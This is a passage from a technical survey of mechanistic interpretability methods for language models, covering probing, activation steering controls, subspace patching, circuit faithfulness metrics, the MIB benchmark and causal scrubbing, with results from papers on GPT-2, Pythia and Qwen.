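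| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards (%) | After deleting random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
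| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries from BERT much more accurately than guessing, which gets about 59%, but deleting the boundaries did not harm word prediction. The word-prediction step therefore doesn't seem to need them, although earlier layers may already have used them. In this experiment, BERT could see the words it was predicting. When those words were hidden, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

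The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 directions leaves only 30, and deleting random directions did nearly as much damage. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. The method failed the control for two of them, grammatical relations and fine parts of speech, because random deletions did more damage than targeted ones.

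They then tried two methods that delete only one direction per class, 41 for grammatical relations. Word prediction accuracy fell to 79% with one method and 87% with the other, compared with 94% for random deletions. The model seems to use grammatical relations, but losing them lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points instead of 87. The random-deletion control is easy to pass, because 41 random directions out of 768 carry little information. A stricter check gives the model the correct labels after the deletion and retrains its final step. That restored accuracy to about 97% with the newer methods but only 87% with the original one, which suggests that the original method had also removed other information.

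### What to compare an intervention with

A random push can have a sizeable effect. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an open model, OLMo, towards or away from a category labelled SOCIAL at six strengths. At the two highest strengths, a random direction lowered the share of SOCIAL outputs by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. Steering away from the category at the lower of those strengths reduced the share by about 24 points, so roughly a quarter of the apparent effect would have come from any push of that size. The steering directions still beat the random one by 18 to 34 points, but the study used only one random direction, and another might have had a different effect.

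A steering direction can outperform random ones and still control something other than what the researcher intended. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) steered four models on multiple-choice questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected. When they constructed the directions, A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. With the same lettering at test time, steering raised the log probability of the intended answer relative to its alternative by 4.63 more than random directions of equal length did. They then changed the lettering so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. Steering still favoured the original letters, by 3.00, while its effect on the intended meaning was −0.33. It also followed the letters more than the meaning under the other four relabellings. On another dataset, of moral judgements, steering mostly followed the meaning,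 so researchers need to run this check separately for each task.

Another control is to check behaviours that the intervention should leave unchanged. Raj (2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*) steered four models on seven behaviours, such as flattering the user. For each one, he picked the strength that changed the behaviour most without lowering scores on three general benchmarks by more than a set limit, then tested the same setting on new questions. The changes in behaviour carried over well (rank correlation 0.945). But only 37.5% of the settings passed both the behaviour and benchmark tests when the limit was one percentage point, compared with 72.7% at three points and 76.8% at five. Some of the failures at one point may be noise, because a loss that small is hard to rule out with at most 1,500 questions per benchmark.

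Raj's directions also did much better than three controls: random directions of equal size, directions fitted to shuffled labels, and directions that disturbed unrelated outputs just as much. But some settings within the budget damaged abilities the three benchmarks didn't cover.

### Components that fill in for each other

An intervention can also miss a real effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a finding by McGrath and colleagues that some normally inactive components take over when researchers ablate another one. For example, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has backup heads that act somewhat like the heads that copy the right name to the output.

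Suppose that ablating N lowers tense accuracy only from 80% to 79%, because neuron M takes over, and that ablating M alone has the same result. If ablating both lowers accuracy to 55%, both single tests were false negatives. Finding such cases requires ablating components together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the group. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested all 31 combinations within groups of five attention heads. A group of twenty would have more than a million.

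### The dispute over patching a subspace

A model may store a concept along a direction that spans many neurons, so researchers often patch only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. Distributed alignment search finds such a direction by adjusting a candidate until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended.

Makelov and colleagues showed with a tiny network how this can go wrong. The network has three hidden values and simply outputs its input:

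$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The value $h_1$ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The value $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero, and $h_3$ carries the input to the output. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the component along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ from a run on 5. The two runs differ by 4 in $h_1$, and the patch splits this difference equally, adding 2 to each of $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, matching the run on 5. But the patch doesn't change $h_3$, which is the only route the network normally uses.

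The same pattern appears in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where the model has to name the person who receives the gift. Each patch is scored by how much of the model's preference for the right name it removes, and above 100% the model tends to prefer the wrong name. Patching a direction in the multi-layer perceptron of layer 8 removed 46.7% of the preference. Without the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output, the patch removed only 13.5%, and patching the whole perceptron slightly strengthened the right answer (−8%). Patching a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, removed 140.7%, and the corresponding checks gave 127.5% and 123.6%.

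"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" recommends searching for directions in the residual stream, because the signal can't bypass it, and confirming a direction's role with other experiments. The paper also argues that misleading directions should be common, since one probably exists in any MLP layer between two components that exchange a signal.

Wu and colleagues agree that this geometry is common but see it as a fact about how networks represent things, not an illusion. In the tiny network above, even $h_3$ fails the test of dropping the part that can't affect the output, because patching what remains would move the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. They also consider the evidence from real models weak. The direction that removed 46.7% of the preference changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it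 to 0.5025, the preference has fallen by half, though the answer stays the same. In their second set of examples, about facts such as where the Eiffel Tower is, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so overfitting is likely.

These objections don't explain one of Makelov and colleagues' results. When they replaced the perceptron's weights with random numbers, the search still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. A successful search is therefore poor evidence about what the trained perceptron does. Makelov and colleagues concede that the perceptron might contain two signals that normally cancel out, but think this is unlikely to be true of every perceptron with such a direction.

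### Hidden pathways planted in real models

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the problem in networks where they had built the hidden pathways themselves and so knew the answer. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, using GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to match a verb to its subject ("The keys near the cabinet *are*") in one task and choose "he" or "she" for someone like a king or queen in the other.

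Each planted unit reads the model's activity $x$ at a later layer along some direction $u$ and computes

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top x - b)$$

They set the threshold $b$ slightly above the largest value that $u^\top x$ reaches on any of the test prompts. The unit therefore stays at zero in normal use and can become active only when an intervention pushes $u^\top x$ past its usual range. To label an intervention, they switched the planted units off. If the intervention had produced the intended answer and the answer now flipped back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

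Measuring how far the patched activation lies from ordinary ones did not reliably identify such cases. On the he/she task, two common distance measures scored an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than chance. Patches that worked through a planted pathway produced activations closer to ordinary ones than sound patches did, perhaps because a small push was enough to trigger the pathway. Reversing the measures wouldn't solve the problem, because they were close to chance on verb agreement in the Pythia models.

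Liu and Chen proposed a test that looks at what happens after the patch. First, they record the range of each later neuron on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer. Then they repeat the patched run while forcing every later neuron to stay within its range. If $m$ is the model's margin for its answer and $m_c$ is the margin after this clamping, the score is

$$\frac{\max(0,\ m - m_c)}{\text{typical margin on ordinary prompts}}$$

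A high score means that the answer depended on activity the model doesn't normally show. Where the planted pathways pushed single neurons out of their ranges, the test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. But clamping is designed to detect such neurons, and Liu and Chen describe these cases as a sanity check. The harder pathways spread their effect over 128 neurons and keep each one within its usual range, so only the combination is abnormal. A variant of the test first moves the activity towards similar ordinary activity and then clamps it. The table gives AUROC on the he/she task.

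| Model | Distance, single neurons out of range | Clamping, single neurons out of range | Clamping, all in range | Variant, all in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The variant helps in the Pythia models, and in Qwen on verb agreement (0.85), but no method tested worked reliably for Qwen on the he/she task.

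Distributed alignment search was very good at finding the planted pathways. On the he/she task, when the pathways involved out-of-range neurons, most of the effect came from the pathways in 81% to 100% of the successful searches. On verb agreement, where the model's own signal is stronger, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen. Penalizing abnormal later activity during the search reduced the share on GPT-2's he/she task from nearly all to under 5%, and the search still succeeded 87% to 89% of the time. Liu and Chen haven't tried the penalty on the larger models.

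These results support Makelov and colleagues' warning about the search, but they don't establish how often real models contain such pathways. Liu and Chen therefore also ran the clamping test on the unmodified models. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task depended on out-of-range activity. They also ran a restricted search that excluded the direction the ordinary search had found and the main directions in which the activations vary. In Pythia-6.9B, with one main direction excluded, this search still succeeded on roughly a quarter to a third of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes was flagged. The most likely explanation is that the model's real signal is spread over more directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

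Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one main direction excluded, the test flagged 49 of the restricted search's 154 successes on verb agreement and 10 of 71 on the he/she task. All 59 flags were at the last token of the prompt, where patching the whole activation produced none. Liu and Chen call them candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model, and clamping itself can cause later components to compensate.

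The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways that involve out-of-range neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same test and cutoff caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that involved such neurons, but at most 2.6% of the in-range ones. The benchmark is also somewhat unstable. In a repeat of one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the clamping test's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

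### Attention heads that pass the usual tests

Papers often say that an attention head has a particular role, such as selecting which calculation to do. Quirke collected the usual evidence for such claims in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times, and then added a harder test.

The clearest case is Qwen2.5-7B answering questions about adding and subtracting times. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 1.875, about a 6.5-fold drop in probability. The largest drop in log probability on any other kind of question was 0.486. A simple classifier could also read information about the task from the selected heads. When Quirke ablated the leading head and then restored its original activation over the prompt, 82% of the damage disappeared. These results might suggest that this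 head signals to the model which operation to perform.

If a head carries the operation a question asks for, copying its activation from an addition question into a matching subtraction question should make the model add. The copy raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a copy from another subtraction question raised it by 1.338. The head was evidently carrying something broader about the prompt. Without the second copy as a control, the first result would have seemed to support the hypothesis.

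Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. In his main results, eight heads or groups of heads that acted while the model was reading the prompt had passed the other tests, but all eight failed to transfer. Some had almost no effect, some had an effect in the wrong direction, and some did no better than the controls.

Log probabilities suggested that one Qwen head mattered more for arithmetic than for other questions. Quirke also checked the answers the model wrote, and the results weakened this claim. Ablating the head damaged about 9% of the arithmetic answers and up to 10% of the answers to other questions, mostly about times.

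The transfer test might reject heads that do carry the operation. As a positive control, Quirke used a direction already known to carry a task. Adding it to a prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. He also trained a small network to add and subtract. In the one training run out of three that formed a compact signal for the operation, the intervention overrode the requested operation. Neither control tested whether an attention head in a large model can override an explicit instruction, as the transfer test required. The heads' failures are therefore good evidence against the published style of argument, which treats necessity and readability as enough to assign a role, but weaker evidence that no head in these models selects the operation.

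## Is a proposed circuit faithful, complete and minimal?

Ablation can show that a model needs a particular head, but most behaviours depend on many parts at once. Proposing a circuit means claiming that its parts together produce the behaviour (faithfulness), that no important part is missing (completeness) and that every part is needed (minimality). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) turned these criteria into measurements in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which proposed the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Later work on circuits still uses these criteria.

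### The circuit and its scores

"Interpretability in the Wild" generated sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. It measured the logit difference, which is the log probability of the right name (Mary) minus that of the repeated one (John). GPT-2 small averages 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name, and gives the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

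The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, each active only at certain positions in the sentence, which amounts to 1.1% of all pairs of head and position. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others pass this on and turn the attention of later heads away from John, and three "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. Two heads work against the right answer, and eight back up the name movers. The team left the multi-layer perceptrons intact while finding and testing the circuit. In an initial check, removing any single perceptron after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of those together destroyed the behaviour, so the circuit is 26 heads plus every perceptron in the model.

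To remove a head, they replaced its activation with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. The average carries no information about which name repeats, but still reflects the fact that a name comes next. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when they remove every head outside the circuit $C$, and $F(M)$ that of the full model. The notation $C \setminus K$ means the circuit without the heads in $K$. The criteria are then:

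- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- Completeness: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit.
- Minimality: for every head $v$ in the circuit, there is a set $K$ of other heads in it for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

A circuit is complete if it and the full model behave similarly when the same heads are removed from both. It is minimal if each of its heads changes its behavior when removed, at least after some other heads have been removed.

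| Criterion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Keep only the circuit | Gap of 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of 3.56 |
| Completeness | Remove random sets of heads, or all heads with one role | Small gaps |
| Completeness | Search greedily for the worst set of heads | Gaps up to 3.09 |
| Minimality | Remove each head after a suitable set of others | Every head matters by at least 1% of 3.56 |

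Testing completeness fully is infeasible, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The greedy search built its sets one head at a time, and the worst sets produced gaps between the circuit and the full model nearly as large as the whole effect. These sets mixed heads with different roles, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads or the two heads that push against the correct answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the circuit the paper recommends. But removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, because the full model kept working without those heads and the circuit did not. The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

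### Faithful but incomplete

The team discovered the backup heads by accident. When they removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over.

*An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* uses a toy example to show how this defeats a faithfulness test. A task has two halves, each worth half a point. Part A does one half. Part B1 does the other half and suppresses part B2, which would otherwise do it. The proposed circuit is A + B1.

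| | Full model | Circuit A + B1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 1 | 1 |
| A removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B1 removed | 1 | 0.5 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful, but without B1 its score falls to 0.5 while the model's stays at 1. Only adding B2 to the circuit closes the gap. Niels and Iván think one can argue either way about whether a circuit should include its backups. The answer seems to depend on the purpose of the analysis. B2 does nothing on ordinary inputs, so an account of the model's normal behaviour can leave it out. But a developer who deletes a circuit to remove a dangerous ability will fail if the circuit omits B2.

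Automatic methods tend to miss parts that can replace each other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that existing methods fully recover parts that must all work together and parts whose effects add up, but do not fully recover interchangeable ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a search for heads that become important only after others are removed, which needs no prior knowledge of which heads are backups. Adding the top eight heads it found to an IOI circuit without backups reduced a measure of incompleteness by about half, from 0.47 to 0.24.

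Minimality has a similar loophole. Suppose part A solves a task alone, while two other parts always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. Removing either one ruins the answer, so both count as necessary, but removing both changes nothing. The circuit of all three is faithful, complete and minimal, and so is A alone. If a researcher treats the two cancelling parts as a single component, the larger circuit is no longer minimal. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes circuits that cannot lose any single part from the smallest circuit that still works, which is much harder to find.

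### The score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reviewed how seven earlier studies tested circuits and found that no two used the same method. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what to replace the original activations with, and at which tokens to do so. They also choose whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

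Miller and colleagues then varied these choices for the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections, or edges, but had tested it by ablating whole heads. This left every connection between the circuit's heads intact, including those that weren't part of the explanation. In a forum post, also titled *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller's team reported a score close to 150% when they ablated the edges outside the circuit instead. The isolated circuit's output then favored Mary much more strongly than the full model's does, so it matched the model less closely than the 87% version did.

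Replacing activations with those from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. Ablating heads at every token, instead of only where they are inactive according to the circuit, also lowered the score. Averaging over more prompts raised it. The team could reproduce the 87% score only by averaging over about four prompts, probably because averages over so few prompts still push the model towards particular wrong names.

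A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether you average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and dividing first gives a substantially higher score. Scores for single prompts also varied widely, and a few exceeded 10,000%, presumably where the model itself barely preferred either name.

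Another circuit recalls an athlete's sport in Pythia-2.8B. Its share of correct answers fell to zero when the team used activations from other prompts as replacements instead of averages. Those prompts were about athletes in other sports, so the replacements pushed the model towards a wrong answer. This doesn't refute the original researchers' finding, because they only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact.

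Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting heads to zero also removes the information that a name comes next, so a circuit that passes this test must include whatever produces that information. Replacing the heads' outputs with averages over similar sentences preserves it. The choice of ablation also mattered in a tiny network whose program they knew exactly. One connection carried only the position of each token, which is the same for every input, so the network needs this connection under zero ablation but not when activations come from another input. Three search algorithms had seemed to miss part of the true circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the team defined the true circuit with the same ablation that the algorithms used and made two of the algorithms work on edges.

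### The criteria as statistical tests

The three criteria have no agreed thresholds for "small" and "large". *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) proposes five tests instead. The first three in the table are strict, and the last two compare a circuit with random circuits.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Meaning of a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs | The circuit and model perform differently |
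| Independence | After removal of the circuit, the model's score is unrelated to the full model's score | Relevant information remains outside the circuit |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does, over 90% of the time | The edge is unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | The circuit is unusually faithful |
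| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | The circuit is unusually important |

For the minimality test, the researchers needed edges that were certainly irrelevant, so they added a random path to the circuit and assumed that its new edges did nothing. Because they tested many edges, they also corrected for multiple comparisons, as the dead salmon study did.

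Of the six circuits given the strict tests, the two from networks compiled from a known program passed all three. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it predicts "ley"), passed independence and minimality. The docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three tests.

In the strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence against it. A poor circuit could pass because the sample was too small, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens. The equivalence test can also be too harsh or too lenient, because it counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. It would fail a circuit that scored 0.001 higher than the model on every input, but pass one that scored far too high on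 half the inputs and far too low on the rest.

The comparisons with random circuits were more favourable. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But removing the IOI or greater-than circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model, which makes no sense if damage measures importance. This happened when the replacement activations came from altered prompts but not when they were zero, so Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit by removal alone.

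Finally, they deleted edges from the circuits, starting with the least important. The IOI circuit could lose about 20% of its edges, and the greater-than circuit about 50%, with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head matters, because a head can be necessary even if some of its connections are not. Wang and colleagues could also choose which other heads to remove before testing each one, so a backup head counted as necessary if it mattered once the name movers were gone.

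### When the worse circuit scores higher

Faithfulness is often used to choose between circuits, so an imperfect score would still be useful if it ranked them correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests whether it does, using pairs of equal-sized circuits. On 100 prompts, the researchers measured faithfulness as the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions. On 100 others, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for the greater-than task, a valid later year. This second measure always used replacement activations from other prompts. A pair is misranked if the circuit that does better on the second measure gets the worse faithfulness score.

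In one experiment, they edited published circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of the components with others. In another, they compared the circuits that four automatic discovery methods found for the same task. The table gives the share of misranked pairs for three kinds of replacement in the faithfulness test.

| Pairs of circuits | Other prompts (%) | Averages (%) | Zeros (%) |
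|---|---|---|---|
| Edited IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Edited greater-than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Edited docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Found by discovery methods, four tasks | 18.0 | 27.6 | 41.2 |

With zero ablation, faithfulness was slightly worse than chance at ranking pairs of greater-than circuits. When it misranked a pair, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score had a rate of valid answers 25.5 percentage points lower, on average, than the other circuit.

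When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the misranking rate for discovered circuits ranged from 13.2% to 24.4%, depending on the method. These errors were much smaller, averaging one or two points. With only 100 test prompts and three replacement prompts for each, a gap that small amounts to a few answers, so many of these pairs were probably near-ties. The larger errors from replacing activations with zeros are stronger evidence of a problem with the score.

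The researchers suggest that circuits are misranked because their parts receive unusual inputs during the test. One circuit may work better with the replaced signals than another without being closer to what the model does. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that were misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the intact model's signals on connections outside the circuits. They tried up to 50 random choices of connections per pair and checked the successful ones on the held-out prompts. This corrected the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of those, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

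The result supports the explanation for these pairs, but a search with 50 attempts might also overturn some correct rankings. The researchers also note that restored signals may give a circuit information it could not compute itself, so the procedure is a diagnostic rather than a better score. Their measure of which circuit is better also relies on replaced activations, so it shows which circuit matches the model's answers under those conditions, but not which is the true mechanism.

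### A common benchmark

In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to make scores comparable by fixing the choices that Miller and colleagues had varied. Every prompt comes with fixed replacement prompts. The benchmark covers four language models and four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The final scores come from a private test set, whose IOI prompts use names and objects that aren't in the public data.

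The benchmark defines faithfulness relative to a model with everything ablated, written $\varnothing$:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference. Faithfulness depends on the baseline. In the invented past-tense example, the circuit chose the right tense 72% of the time and the full model 80%, a ratio of 90%. If the model still got 50% right with everything ablated, the circuit's faithfulness would be (72 − 50)/(80 − 50) = 22/30, or 73%.

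Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarize the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that perform the task well, including those that outperform the model. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so an $f$ of 150% counts against a circuit as much as an $f$ of 50%. The distance is the better measure when the goal is to explain the model. Using many sizes also favors methods that find small circuits, which replaces a separate test of minimality.

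Random circuits had a distance of about 0.7. The best methods reached 0.01 to 0.03 on IOI, but only 0.18 on the harder science questions. The benchmark also includes a network trained to contain a known circuit, and the best method identified that circuit's edges with an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.44 for random scores. One discovery method had a distance of 0.03 on GPT-2's IOI task when it searched with activations from the replacement prompts, and 0.29 when it searched with averages. But on the known circuit, the version using averages did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73. The benchmark always tests with replacement prompts, so part of the other version's advantage in faithfulness may come from searching and testing with the same kind of ablation.

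*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition built on the benchmark, entries that combined several methods or filtered out components with unstable effects did particularly well. But the benchmark's circuit scores only measure how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is replaced. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore adds a "kill" score, which measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit itself is replaced. In the toy example, A + B1 would have perfect faithfulness but an imperfect kill score, because B2 would still do half the task.

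### What a high score supports

A high faithfulness score supports the claim that a circuit's parts are enough, on average, to reproduce a behaviour on the tested prompts under the chosen ablation. It doesn't show that the model depends on these parts, or that they suffice on each prompt. A large enough circuit can also score well without explaining much. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer, and a set of 189 did better than the whole model. Random sets of heads did far worse, so the selected heads matter, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not find a sparse circuit.

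To judge such a score, a reader needs to know which ablation was used, how much the score varies across prompts, and how a random circuit of the same size scores. If the claim is that the model relies on the circuit, the reader also needs to know the effect of removing it. The IOI circuit does well on several of these points. It beats much larger random circuits, and "Are We Recovering Mechanisms?" found that it gave the same answer as the model on 99% of held-out prompts. It still fails the equivalence test, because two systems can choose the same name with very different confidence. Variengien, who helped find the circuit, later tested it with causal scrubbing, a stricter method. He still thought it was probably one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but concluded that many more paths matter and that nobody has a short way to describe them.

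## How does causal scrubbing test a whole hypothesis?

A circuit's faithfulness score doesn't depend on what the researcher thinks each part does. If Wang and colleagues had mislabelled every head in the IOI circuit, the same heads would still have recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a method that also tests whether the labels are correct.

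An explanation of a model implies that many changes to its activations are harmless. If neuron N contributes only whether a sentence is in the past tense, then replacing its activation on "She sang" with its activation on "They walked home" shouldn't make the model's predictions worse. Causal scrubbing makes every replacement that a hypothesis permits at once and measures how much worse the predictions get.

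### How the replacements work

A hypothesis consists of two graphs and a mapping between them. One graph is the model's own computation, with nodes such as attention heads, and the other is a simpler graph of steps that a person can understand. The mapping links each simple step to a node in the model, without specifying how that node encodes the step's value.

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, illustrate this with a small network that reads three numbers. Nodes A, B and C feed into node D, which outputs the answer. Under the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is over 3, B checks whether the second number is over 3, and D checks whether at least one of them is. C and the third number don't matter. Suppose the network is running on (5, 6, 7), and the replacement activations come from a run on (8, 0, 4).

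| Node | Value on (5, 6, 7) under the hypothesis | Value on (8, 0, 4) | Swap allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | True | Yes |
| B | True | False | No |
| C | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Yes |
| D | True | True | Yes |

The algorithm works back from the output. D's activation can come from any input with a first or second number over 3, so suppose the algorithm draws (8, 0, 4). It rebuilds D's activation from new parts instead of copying it from a normal run on that input. A's activation must come from an input whose first number, like 8, is over 3, such as (9, 1, 2). B's must come from an input whose second number, like 0, is not over 3, such as (1, 2, 9). C's comes from a random input, and so do the second and third numbers that A receives. The algorithm then compares D's output with the correct answer for the original input, (5, 6, 7), and repeats the procedure for many inputs.

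If the hypothesis is wrong, some of these replacements make the output wrong. Suppose the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9 and B really checks whether the second number is over 5. A third of the replacements for a "true" value of B would have a 4 or a 5 as the second number, which would make B false. D would then give the wrong answer whenever the first number was 3 or less.

In the worst case, causal scrubbing's running time grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, because every path from input to output needs its own inputs. Testing Redwood Research's most detailed hypothesis about a small network meant combining up to 51 inputs in one run.

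### Scoring, and why the replacements come from real inputs

The score is based on the loss, the penalty for bad predictions that training tries to reduce:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the intact model's loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the replacements, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the model's outputs are shuffled among the inputs. A score of 100% means the replacements left the average loss unchanged. Scores can also be negative or exceed 100%, and Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage isn't very meaningful as a fraction.

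The choice of ablation affects this score, as it affects a circuit's score. Chan and colleagues use activations from other inputs because the claim that a part doesn't matter usually means it carries no relevant information about the current input. The model may still need the part to produce values of the usual size and spread. Activations from random inputs keep that size and spread and break only the link to the current input, whereas zero or the average activation may be a value the part never produces.

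Setting a part's activation to zero can also hide its role by triggering a backup part. Using the part's activation from another input instead keeps it active but makes it pass on the wrong information, so performance drops, which shows that the model was using the part.

### The parenthesis checker

Redwood's team first applied the method to a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer, which classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. On random strings, the model was right 99.99% of the time and had a loss of 0.0003, compared with 4.30 when its outputs were shuffled. The team thought the model tracked the nesting depth from right to left. A string is balanced if the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. Under the first hypothesis, two heads indicated whether the counts of "(" and ")" were equal, and a third indicated whether the depth had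 stayed at or above zero.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads for equal counts, one for depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adds how the two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Instead adds that the third head checks depth position by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with a corrected measure of depth | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
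| Both additions, with the corrected measure | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The 88% score did not reveal that the first hypothesis was missing a check. Strings that pass the equal-count test usually pass the stricter test too, so swapping one for another lowers the score only slightly. The team found the missing check by plotting the heads' outputs, which showed that one of the two heads often treated strings starting with ")" as unbalanced even when their counts were equal.

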